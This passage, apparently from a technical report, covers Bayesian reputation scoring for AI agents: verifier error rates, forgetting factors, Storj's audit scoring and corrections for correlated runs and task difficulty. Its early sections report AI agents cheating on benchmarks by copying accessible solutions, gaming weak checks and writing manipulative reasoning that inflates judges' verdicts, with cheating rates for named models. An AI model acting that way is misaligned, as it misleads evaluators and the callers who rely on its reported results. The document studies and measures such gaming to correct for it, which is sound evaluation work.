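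Persuasive text can also mislead judges. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judges put the success rate of an agent that wrote manipulative reasoning about 20 points too high. Li found no such effect when judges saw agents' ordinary closing messages, so the risk may come mainly from text written to persuade.

Human review is the usual reference, but reviewers sometimes disagree or miss failures. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on success 88.4% of the time and settled the remaining cases by discussion. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

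### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also pass a check without doing the intended work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering jobs, includes in its definition of this behavior that the agent pursues the measured score instead. Its reviewers judge this by what the agent did and never require a stated intention, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal.

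Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. Two language-model judges examined each run, and a third settled disagreements. Confirming a violation required evidence of a concrete bypass or misrepresentation, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the share was 2% for GPT-5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Many agents had found reference solutions that the benchmark left accessible. Test conditions varied, so the comparison is rough, but raw pass rates clearly overstated some models' performance far more than others'.

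An agent that doesn't cheat on one kind of task may still cheat on another. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra never cheated in the software category, which fits Luo and colleagues' result, but its overall rate was 47%. Reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating but did not end it. The rates include unsuccessful attempts, so they measure agents' willingness to cheat, not how much cheating raises their scores.

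*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on ordinary tasks that take people more than eight hours.

How an evaluator counts runs in which the agent cheated can matter more than everything else in a score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating. METR considers neither figure reliable.

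A ranking should count detected cheating as failure. If the operator dropped such runs instead, an agent facing a task it couldn't do would lose nothing by trying to cheat. The rule should apply even when an agent copies a correct solution and the caller receives working code, because the run is little evidence of how the agent would do on a problem that nobody has solved yet. The task description must state what help is allowed, since looking up a published solution is often reasonable.

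### How verifier errors change a ranking

Two numbers describe a verifier's errors. Sensitivity is the share of good runs that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad runs that it rejects. Together with the agent's true success rate, they determine how often the agent passes:

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

The first term covers good runs that pass, and the second covers bad runs that slip through. Solving for the true rate gives a correction long used in medical screening, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language-model judges:

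true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A verifier with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.80 would pass 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725 of the runs of an honest agent whose true success rate is 0.70. The correction recovers the 0.70. If these error rates were the same for every agent, the ranking would keep its order even without the correction, but differences between agents would shrink by a quarter.

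Suppose a second agent has a true rate of only 0.60 but finds where the checks are weak, so that specificity falls to 0.50 for its runs. It passes 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77 of them and ranks above the honest agent. More data makes this wrong ranking look more certain. After 1,000 runs each, the posteriors would give a probability of about 99% that the second agent is better.

Correcting both agents' pass rates with the same error rates cannot repair the ranking, because the agent with the higher pass rate still gets the higher estimate. The correction returns the honest agent to 0.70 but gives the second agent (0.77 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.76, which widens the false lead from 4.5 to 6 points. Only the second agent's own specificity of 0.50 gives the right estimate for it, (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.60.

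A judge's error rates can differ between agents even when nobody cheats. Across Li's 35 coding agents, the share of failed attempts that a judge accepted ranged from 2% to 95%. Judges were more likely to accept failures from agents that solved more tasks, perhaps because their wrong answers looked more convincing. The judges still ranked the agents roughly as the tests did, but they were less reliable when two agents were closely matched. When Li corrected each new version's score using the judge's error rates on its predecessor, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li treated the test results as a reference standard rather than the truth because tests can also be wrong, and their flaws may account for some of the variation between agents.

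A shared correction can strengthen a wrong conclusion. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. The first was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but it came out 12.7 points behind in one judge's raw verdicts and 33 points behind after the shared correction.

### Checking the verifier for each agent

Hidden checks make it harder for an agent to fit its work to the test. *SpecBench* (2026) uses visible tests for individual features of a program and hidden tests for combinations of them, and treats the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of gaming. An agent that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones has not necessarily cheated, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, but an operator can count the run as a failure either way. The operator must keep the hidden checks out of the agent's reach and should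 replace them regularly, since developers can learn about them from repeated results. Luo and colleagues found that blocking one route to a solution could leave another open, so they audited new attempts after each repair.

Later events can expose errors that every immediate check missed. A supplier might dispute B's invoice total a month after it passed those checks, and the operator could then mark the run as a failure instead. Such outcomes are hard to fake but arrive slowly, and a lack of complaints does not prove that the work was right. Relying on them also favours new agents, whose failures have had less time to surface. An operator can reduce this advantage by waiting the same period before finalising each run's result.

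The most direct safeguard is for people to recheck a random sample of each agent's runs, including those the verifier rejected. The operator can then correct the verifier's pass rate on all runs by adding the human pass rate in the sample minus the verifier's pass rate in the sample. For the agent that exploits weak checks, this would give about 0.77 + (0.60 − 0.77) = 0.60. With 1,000 runs and 100 rechecks per agent, this method would rank the two agents correctly about 96% of the time, assuming the human verdicts are correct. The human verdicts alone would do so about 93% of the time, so most of the information comes from the rechecks. Li likewise found that with 80 labelled tasks, adding a judge narrowed the uncertainty in a comparison by only 5%.

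Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with their uncertainty. This can require many human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the uncertainty range for a success rate to ten points takes about 200 human-labelled cases, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Specificity is especially hard to estimate for good agents, because 100 random runs of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time contain only about ten failures. Li's results suggest that a new version of an agent also needs a new sample.

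### Recording how each result was checked

A success confirmed by an expert is better evidence than one confirmed by a quick automated scan, but a simple count of successes weights them equally. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes recording the difference. Before the work starts, the caller chooses a verification regime, which specifies the properties to check, the method and the conditions for success. Each result is then recorded with the agent, task, regime, outcome, time and strength of verification, along with an integrity field for later disputes, reversals or penalties. Strength is recorded as a rank. For example, automated tests rank above static analysis, which inspects code without running it, and below a review by an expert who tries to find faults.

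In one example, a caller needs a security audit. One agent has completed ten security tasks that automated scanners checked, while another has succeeded in 85% of 30 audits that experts reviewed. The framework favours the second agent because its evidence is stronger.

AgentReputation proposes a design that has not yet been tested, and it leaves open how to measure strength. A rank also doesn't determine how much less a weakly checked run should count. Even a good set of weights would not remove the bias. If the operator gave each weakly checked run a tenth of the normal weight, 1,000 runs by the agent that exploits weak checks would count as 100, but they would still give a success rate of 77%. The label is more useful for keeping separate counts for each regime, so that the operator can estimate how often each regime is wrong about each agent.

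Existing registries often lack the information needed to recheck feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback on three blockchains that use ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries. Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback records contained neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

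## Computing the posterior and discounting old evidence

Once the verifier has judged every run, two counts summarize an agent's record on one kind of task: its successes, s, and its failures, f. Bayes' rule turns these counts into a posterior if we assume that the agent has the same unknown success rate, θ, on every run and that the runs are independent given θ. Agents change over time, and discounting old runs is a way to relax the first assumption.

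### From counts to a posterior

A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), gives each rate θ between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. An agent with success rate θ produces a particular sequence of s successes and f failures with probability θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ × θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ = θᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ᶠ⁻¹.

The product has the same form as the prior, so a prior of Beta(a, b) becomes a posterior of Beta(a + s, b + f), and the operator only has to add. Statisticians call a and b pseudo-counts because they enter the sum exactly as real successes and failures do. The evidence mass, N = a + b + s + f, is the total of pseudo-counts and counted runs. The posterior then has

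mean = (a + s) / N and variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (N + 1).

The mean is also the probability that the next run succeeds. The lower credible bound is the value that the agent's success rate exceeds with 95% probability. It has no simple formula, but spreadsheets can compute it. In Excel, BETA.INV(0.05, 10, 2) gives the bound for Beta(10, 2).

This example uses the same three invoice agents, with new records that replace the earlier ones. A has succeeded in 9 of 10 runs and B in 160 of 200, while C has just registered. The prior is Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely.

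| Agent | Posterior | Evidence mass | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(10, 2) | 12 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| B | Beta(161, 41) | 202 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| C | Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The two pseudo-counts pull A's mean below its raw success rate of 0.90, towards one half, but have almost no effect on B's. One more failure would lower A's mean by about 6 points and B's by about 0.4.

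*MDForge* uses the same prior, but each of its expert agents receives at most five results within a task. Even five successes out of five give a mean of 0.86 and a bound of only 0.61. These scores are enough to penalize a clearly unreliable expert, but not to distinguish good experts from each other.

### Choosing the prior

Beta(1, 1) makes a success rate of 3% as likely as one of 83%, which few operators would believe about agents in a working marketplace. An operator with data on other agents can fit a prior to them. Suppose invoice agents have an average success rate m of 0.70, and their true rates have a variance v of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of ten points. The beta distribution with this mean and variance has

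a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1 = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20,

so a is 14 and b is 6. The operator has to estimate v from observed rates, which vary more than the true ones because some agents were lucky. If every agent has 100 runs, luck adds about 0.002. The operator would therefore see a variance of 0.012 and should subtract 0.002 before using the formula.

| Agent | Mean with Beta(1, 1) | Mean with Beta(14, 6) | 5% bound with Beta(1, 1) | 5% bound with Beta(14, 6) |
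|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The fitted prior lowers A's mean below B's, since ten runs are weak evidence that A is much better than the average agent. A's bound hardly changes because the prior lowers the estimate but also makes it more certain. C gains the most, as would anyone who dropped a bad record and registered again.

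The strength of the prior matters as much as its mean. *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (Jøsang and Haller, 2007) suggests tracking the whole community's average reputation and using it as every member's starting point. The paper normally sets the prior's total weight to 2 but allows a larger one. With an average of 0.70 and a weight of 2, C would start from Beta(1.4, 0.6). Its mean would again be 0.70, but its bound would be only 0.18, as if the operator knew almost nothing about how much agents differ.

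A fitted prior can also be too high for new agents. Agents with long records are often the ones that callers kept choosing, so their average is likely to be higher than that of new agents. Fitting the prior to the first 20 runs of every agent that ever registered, including those that have left, would avoid this.

### Graded outcomes, delay and cost

Some failures are worse than others. An invoice agent that reports an unreadable scan does less harm than one that returns a wrong total. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to several outcomes, with one count for each. Jøsang and Haller estimate the probability of outcome i as

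(Rᵢ + C × aᵢ) / (R + C),

where Rᵢ is the number of times outcome i occurred, R is the total number of runs, aᵢ is the prior probability of the outcome and C is the weight of the prior, normally 2. If an agent returns seven correct totals, two reports of unreadable scans and one wrong total, and each outcome has a prior probability of one third, the estimates are 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. Separate counts also avoid the drawback of partial credit, because they distinguish ten middling results from five excellent and five useless ones.

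Under the default prior, the probability of success starts at one half when there are two outcomes, but at one third when failure is split into two kinds. The agent above scores 0.64 for success only because the operator described its failures in more detail. A simple count of successes and failures would have given it 0.67. An operator can prevent this by setting the prior probability of success first and dividing the rest among the kinds of failure.

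Delay and cost are amounts, so they need a different distribution. The simplest choice for delay is an exponential distribution, whose posterior needs only the number of calls and their total time, both of which are in OAT-Lite records. Agent B's sample record listed 40 calls and 88 seconds. If the prior is worth one earlier call of 3 seconds, the estimated average delay is (3 + 88) / (1 + 40), or about 2.2 seconds. If the software cuts off a call after 60 seconds, the total includes those seconds but the count excludes the call, because nobody knows how long it would have taken.

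The exponential distribution implies many very short delays, which is unrealistic for agents that always need a few seconds. Fitting a normal distribution to the logarithm of the delay is often better, but it requires the individual delays. A caller with a deadline can instead count how often the agent finishes in time and use the beta distribution again.

An agent's price per attempt is meaningful only alongside its success rate. An agent that charges half a credit per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs about 0.63 credits per correct total.

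### Forgetting old runs

A long record makes an agent's posterior slow to respond to changes in its performance. If Agent B began to fail every invoice, its posterior mean would fall below 0.6 only after 67 failures. With ten times as many past runs, it would take 667.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. The operator multiplies both old counts by λ before adding each new result:

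s ← λs + x and f ← λf + (1 − x),

where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The latest run counts as 1, the one before it as λ, the one before that as λ², and so on. The operator stores only the two running totals. After many runs, the counts add up to

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ),

which is 20 runs at λ = 0.95 and 1,000 at λ = 0.999.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, illustrate the effect with an extreme λ of 0.5. After five successes, the probability of another success is 0.86 under the ordinary posterior and 0.75 under the decayed one. A single failure then lowers these to 0.75 and just under 0.50.

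The order of results now matters. At λ = 0.95, Agent A's mean is 0.84 if its only failure was its first run, but 0.80 if the failure was its latest run.

Forgetting also limits how certain an operator can become. At λ = 0.95, the posterior for an agent that never fails approaches Beta(21, 1), so its lower bound can't exceed 0.87 however long its record is. If B kept succeeding 80% of the time, its bound would settle at about 0.62 instead of 0.75. At λ = 0.999, the limit for an agent that never fails is 0.997.

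The same formula determines how fast a score falls. Suppose an agent with a near-perfect score starts failing every run. If we ignore the prior, each failure multiplies the agent's discounted success count by λ while the discounted total stays at 1/(1 − λ), so after n failures its score is λⁿ. The score drops below 0.6 after 10 straight failures at λ = 0.95 and after 511 at λ = 0.999.

The prior can fade along with the runs or keep its full weight. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which simulates how opinions spread among language-model agents, discounts only the evidence, so each agent's view keeps drifting back to its starting point. In a ranking, this narrows the range of possible scores when the prior is strong and λ is low. With the fitted prior Beta(14, 6) and λ = 0.95, the prior weighs as much as all the discounted runs together, so a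 perfect agent could never score above 0.85, and one that always failed would never fall below 0.35. An operator who wants a strong prior therefore needs a higher λ or has to let the prior fade.

Operators can discount old evidence by run or by time. Jøsang and Haller discount once per time period, so the score of an agent that stops working drifts back to the prior, whereas discounting by run leaves it unchanged. But if runs lose half their weight every seven days, an agent with 5 runs a day accumulates evidence equivalent to about 53 full-weight runs, and one with 500 a day accumulates about 5,300. Discounting by run gives both agents the same limit, but the busier agent can replace its evidence within hours.

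Another choice is how much one long job should count. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated repeatedly while one of them secretly tried to prevent agreement. After each game, every agent counted the others' helpful and unhelpful acts. The software normalised the counts for each game so that a long game did not outweigh a short one, and a beta posterior with a forgetting factor then converted them into trust scores. The scores reliably identified the saboteur. However, the agents reached significantly more agreements only when their instructions explained how to use the scores, so an orchestrator given posteriors may also need to be told how to use them.

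### Storj's storage nodes

Storj, a cloud storage company, has used this rule on thousands of computers that strangers run. It stores pieces of customers' files on these computers, called nodes, and regularly audits each node by requesting a random piece. A node that can't return it fails. The score therefore comes from the company's own checks, not ratings.

Storj's design paper *Reputation scoring* adopted Jøsang and Ismail's model with λ = 0.99. A later code change, *pkg/overlay*, lowered λ from 1 to 0.95 and raised the score at which Storj disqualifies a node from 0.5 to 0.6.

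Storj's score had a memory of only 20 audits, so a few minutes of failures could get a node paused despite a long record of passing. In *Score calculation correct?*, a post on Storj's forum, a node operator named Sasha asked why Storj had paused a node that had failed only 15 of 11,906 audits. The node's two counts were 11.97 and 8.03, which gave a score of 0.599. These counts match ten straight failures from a perfect score, since 20 × 0.95¹⁰ is 11.97, rather than the 15 in a row that another user guessed. The other five failures must have happened so much earlier that they no longer affected the counts.

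The short memory also made scores fluctuate when nothing had changed. In *Tuning audit scoring*, a user called BrightSilence simulated a node that had lost 15% of its data. Its score should have stayed near 0.85 but swung widely, and nodes missing more than 10% of their data could survive almost indefinitely. In theory, the score of a node with 15% loss has a standard deviation of 0.057 at λ = 0.95 and 0.008 at λ = 0.999.

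BrightSilence proposed raising λ to 0.999 and making each failure count far more than a success. A Storj engineer rejected the extra weight because the score would no longer be the chance of passing the next audit. In BrightSilence's simulation, for example, a node missing 2% of its data scored 0.79 instead of 0.98.

The engineer looked for settings that would keep nodes with 2% data loss and remove those with 4%. The final plan in *Tuning audit scoring* kept equal weights, and Storj adopted it in August 2022 through Paul Cannon's code change *satellite/reputation* (2022).

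| Setting | Before August 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting factor λ | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Audits remembered, 1/(1 − λ) | 20 | 1,000 |
| Starting counts for a new node | 1 success, 0 failures | 1,000 successes, 0 failures |
| Score that leads to disqualification | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Straight failures from a perfect score to disqualification | 10 | 41 |

Each change depends on the others. Raising λ alone would have let a dead node stay on the network for 511 audits, but the higher threshold reduces this to 41. The higher threshold is safe only because scores now vary little. A node with 2% data loss averages 0.98, more than six standard deviations above the threshold. A node with 4% data loss averages close to the threshold and eventually falls below it. If new nodes still started with a single success, failing the first audit would halve their score. The new starting counts were so different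 that Storj reset the scores of all remaining nodes.

Operators reported steadier scores in *New audit scoring is live*. One node's score, which had fluctuated between 85 and 100, settled at around 99.85. Storj disqualified dozens of another operator's nodes within hours because they had earlier lost more than 4% of their data. Some operators worried about temporary faults such as a loose cable. Storj's update code (2022) discounts old evidence with each audit, not with elapsed time, so a busy node can accumulate 41 failures in only minutes.

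Storj does not count every problem in the same posterior. Its settings file (2021) keeps λ = 0.95 and a cut-off of 0.6 for audits that end in an unknown error, which lead to suspension first. For time online, Storj uses a rolling window, which Alexey (2026) gave as 30 days in a forum reply. A bad day counts in full for those 30 days and then drops out of the window.

A marketplace could copy most of this, but not the starting counts. They give every new node a perfect score, which works for Storj because it only has to decide which nodes to remove. In a ranking, they would put Agent C at the top. Storj's score is also just the mean, and because the prior contains no failures, a new node has no meaningful lower bound.

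### When forgetting helps

Storj found its settings by simulation. ElSalamouny and colleagues derived a formula for the error that forgetting causes when an agent's behaviour changes. They modelled the agent with a hidden Markov model, in which it is always in one of several unobservable states. Each state has its own success rate, and after every run the agent either stays in its state or moves to another with a fixed probability. The error is the expected squared difference between the predicted and true chance that the next run succeeds.

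The paper's example has four states with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. An agent that leaves its state is equally likely to move to any of the others. The formula gives the following typical errors (square roots of the expected squared error).

| Average runs between changes | Best λ | Error at best λ | Error at λ = 0.95 | Error at λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
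| 100 | about 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | about 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The best memory is much shorter than the time between changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from Buchegger and Le Boudec, λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of runs over which behaviour stays the same. For an agent that changes every 1,000 runs, the rule gives λ = 0.999, which produces more than three times the error of λ = 0.95. However, the changes in this example are very large. An agent whose success rate moves only between 0.80 and 0.75 needs a longer memory, because 20 runs are too few to detect a difference of five percentage points.

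In the example, no forgetting works best when an agent is more likely to switch than to stay, because the long-run average predicts the next run better than recent runs do. An agent that never changes also needs no forgetting. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting makes sense only when changes are fairly rare, and that even then the result depends heavily on the choice of λ.

The operator can also predict directly with a hidden Markov model. Suppose B has a good state with a success rate of 0.9, a bad state with a success rate of 0.3, and a 2% chance of switching after each run. The operator is 95% sure that B is in the good state, so B's chance of success is 0.87. Three straight failures would happen one time in a thousand in the good state and about a third of the time in the bad one. After three such failures, the model's estimate of B's chance of success falls to 0.34, while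 a beta posterior with λ = 0.95 and a similar starting score would still give about 0.75.

The operator first has to learn the states and switching probabilities from data. ElSalamouny (2011), in *Probabilistic trust models in network security*, fitted two-state models to simulated sequences of 200 results from the four-state agent. These models predicted better than the beta posterior at most values of λ. When states lasted a long time, the beta posterior did slightly better with a well-chosen λ, but ElSalamouny knew of no formal way to find that λ without knowing the agent's true behavior. Combining sequences from several callers improves the fit, but each sequence must list the results in order, and OAT-Lite's totals don't preserve the order.

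*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) presents a method that doesn't require λ to be set by hand. It treats an agent's history like an adviser, comparing the behaviour predicted from that history with what the agent then did, and gives the history less weight when the prediction was poor. In the paper's simulations, the estimates were accurate for agents whose behaviour changed often. However, the paper assumes that agents don't respond to incentives, so the method isn't designed for agents that time their bad behaviour to exploit the discount.

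### Starting a new posterior for a new version

Gradually forgetting old runs is useful when an agent changes without notice. When a developer replaces the model behind Agent B, the operator may know the exact date and so need not wait for the old runs to fade. But discarding B's entire record would put it level with Agent C, even though a new version usually shares instructions, tools and a developer with the old one.

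A compromise is to keep B's mean of 0.80 and reduce its evidence mass. The right reduction depends on how much success rates usually move between versions, which an operator can measure on agents that have already changed versions. If they typically move by eight points, B's uncertainty should grow from about 3 points to 8.5, which cuts its evidence mass from 202 to about 22. Agent A's mass would fall only from 12 to 7 because its estimate was already uncertain.

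The next table gives B's mean after 20 runs of the new version, both if that version is worse than the old one and if it is better.

| Treatment of the old record | New version succeeds in 10 of 20 | New version succeeds in 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep in full | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Keep the mean, cut the mass to 22 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Start again from Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.91 |

A new version of an agent should get a new posterior when two versions of one agent tend to differ as much as two unrelated agents do, because the old record is then uninformative. Switching to a different model family might justify this, but rewording an instruction usually would not. The operator should confirm the change before allowing a fresh start. Otherwise, under the fitted prior, an agent that succeeded in 30 of 100 runs could raise its mean from 0.37 to 0.70 just by announcing a new version.

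Developers may also change an agent without telling anyone, or their model provider may update the model without their knowledge. The operator can look for such changes by comparing recent runs with the posterior. If B hadn't changed, the chance of it getting 10 or fewer of its next 20 invoices right would be less than 1%, so a result that poor would justify cutting the evidence mass. Checking many agents repeatedly will produce some false alarms, so the threshold should be stricter in that case.

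Old evidence would be easier to discount if the telemetry recorded the agent's version. OAT-Lite has a field for the version of its own definitions but none for the version of the agent, so a caller's report can mix runs from before and after a change to the agent.

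## Checking the model's assumptions about tasks and samples

Calculating Agent B's posterior as Beta(161, 41) assumes that its 200 runs are independent and come from the same mix of tasks that other agents face. More data does not make these assumptions true in a real marketplace, where one odd invoice layout can make ten runs fail at once, callers send easier work to some agents than to others, and agents may turn tasks down.

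### Runs that succeed or fail together

Suppose B's 200 invoices came in 20 batches of ten, each from one supplier. If B misreads a supplier's layout, it will probably get most of that batch wrong, so the tenth invoice adds little to the first nine. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in results that lies between batches. It is 0 if batches make no difference and 1 if every batch succeeds or fails as a whole. With m runs per batch, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys:

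design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 200/3.7 ≈ 54 independent runs. B's mean hardly changes, but its standard deviation rises from 0.03 to 0.05 and its 5% bound falls from 0.75 to just under 0.70.

The operator can detect correlation between runs in a batch by measuring how much the number of successes varies from batch to batch. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the count in a batch of 10 independent runs would have a variance of 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. If the runs had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be about 5.9. The ratio of the second variance to the first, about 3.7, is the design effect.

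Repeated runs of one task are an extreme case of correlated samples. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each under two prompts. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744. Intervals that treated all runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

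Agents vary more from run to run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. Adding new tasks still usually improves precision more than repeating old ones. In one of the paper's examples, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. However, the paper's recommended formula for the error bar on an agent's accuracy divides by the total number of runs, which treats them all as independent despite these correlations.

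Dividing the counts by the design effect is a quick fix. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes it as a first approximation to a beta-binomial model, in which each batch has its own success rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) draw the batch rates from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where θ is the overall rate and a small d means that batches differ a lot. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a d of about 2.3, but the operator doesn't need to know d in advance. A program draws thousands of candidate pairs of θ and d, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed batch totals, and estimates the posterior for θ from the weighted draws.

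Bowyer and colleagues tested this method on simulated grouped data, where they knew the true rates. It was the only method they compared whose intervals contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. Intervals based on clustered standard errors, the adjustment that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposes for related questions, contained the true rate too rarely on small samples.

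The beta-binomial model matters most when callers send very different numbers of runs. Suppose one caller sends B 110 invoices and 90 other callers send one each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs for the same caller. As an estimate of how B does for callers in general, the raw success rate is only as precise as one from about 11 independent runs, because more than half the runs come from one caller. Putting the average group size into the formula, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* considers a reasonable approximation, would give 147. The beta-binomial model gives the large caller's runs less weight, which raises the equivalent number of independent runs to about 93. OAT-Lite records identify the caller but not the batch or prompt, so an operator can use them to group runs by caller but not by the other two.

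Outages also make runs fail together. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) re-runs or flags attempts interrupted by an outside fault and never counts them against the model. Mustahsan and colleagues instead count timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers because users would experience them as failures. A marketplace could exclude runs that its own platform interrupted and count those that failed on the agent's servers, since callers would run into those failures again. It should identify outages from its own logs rather than from developers' reports.

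Different agents can also fail on the same tasks, especially if they use the same model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents on one model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but they did so on 36.3%. Each agent's posterior can still be right, but a caller who hires the second-ranked agent as a backup for the first may get little protection.

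### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The posterior also assumes that agents face comparable tasks. In this example, Agent Y is better than Agent X at both easy and hard tasks, but X has the higher overall success rate because 90% of its tasks were easy.

| Agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 171 of 180 (95%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 181 of 200 (0.905) |
| Y | 97 of 100 (97%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 157 of 200 (0.785) |

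Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the pooled counts give a probability of more than 99.9% that X is better.

Random assignment prevents the problem even if nobody knows what makes a task hard. If both agents received random tasks, half of them easy, X would score about 0.725 and Y about 0.785. But callers often want to choose an agent themselves, so an operator may be able to randomise only some of the work.

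Stratification works on existing records. The operator computes separate posteriors for easy and hard tasks, then combines them using the same mix for every agent. With half easy and half hard tasks, X's mean is 0.72 and Y's is 0.78, and the probability that Y is better is about 83%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from X's record on hard tasks, which contains only 20 runs. As with the criteria for success, the operator should set the difficulty labels beforehand, using something measurable such as page count or scan resolution.

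Two groups are a crude description of difficulty. Item response theory, which comes from the study of human tests, gives every task its own difficulty and every agent an ability. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability)).

An agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher. On this scale, Y leads X by 0.53 on easy tasks and 0.41 on hard ones, so one ability value per agent fits the example fairly well.

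Software estimates all abilities and difficulties together. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that a task's raw failure rate would be a misleading measure of difficulty because it also depends on how capable the models that attempted the task were. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) calls item response theory the "bedrock" of current AI evaluation but warns that ability is not the same as average success. An operator should therefore convert abilities into predicted success rates on a stated mix of tasks.

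Several 2026 studies applied the method to agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to an incomplete table of agents' results on tasks. Given a random success and a random failure, the model gives the success the higher probability 93.7% of the time, but the researchers measured this on the same results they used to fit the model. A high difficulty estimate may also reflect a strict verifier or an impossible task.

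A difficulty model can correct a ranking only when agents have attempted different tasks. In *CWE-bench* (2026), every agent attempted all 250 security tasks four times, so the fitted abilities put the agents in the same order as their raw success rates. The model still helped to describe the gaps between them, predicting success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents on a task of median difficulty.

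The agents' records must also be connected. A marketplace usually sends each invoice to a single agent, and if X and Y have no tasks in common, the results alone can't show whether X is better or its invoices are easier. A Bayesian program will still print an answer, but that answer comes from the prior. The operator can connect the records by sending some tasks to several agents, or it can predict each task's difficulty from its features. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites a finding that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs, so an estimate of human working time may be a useful feature.

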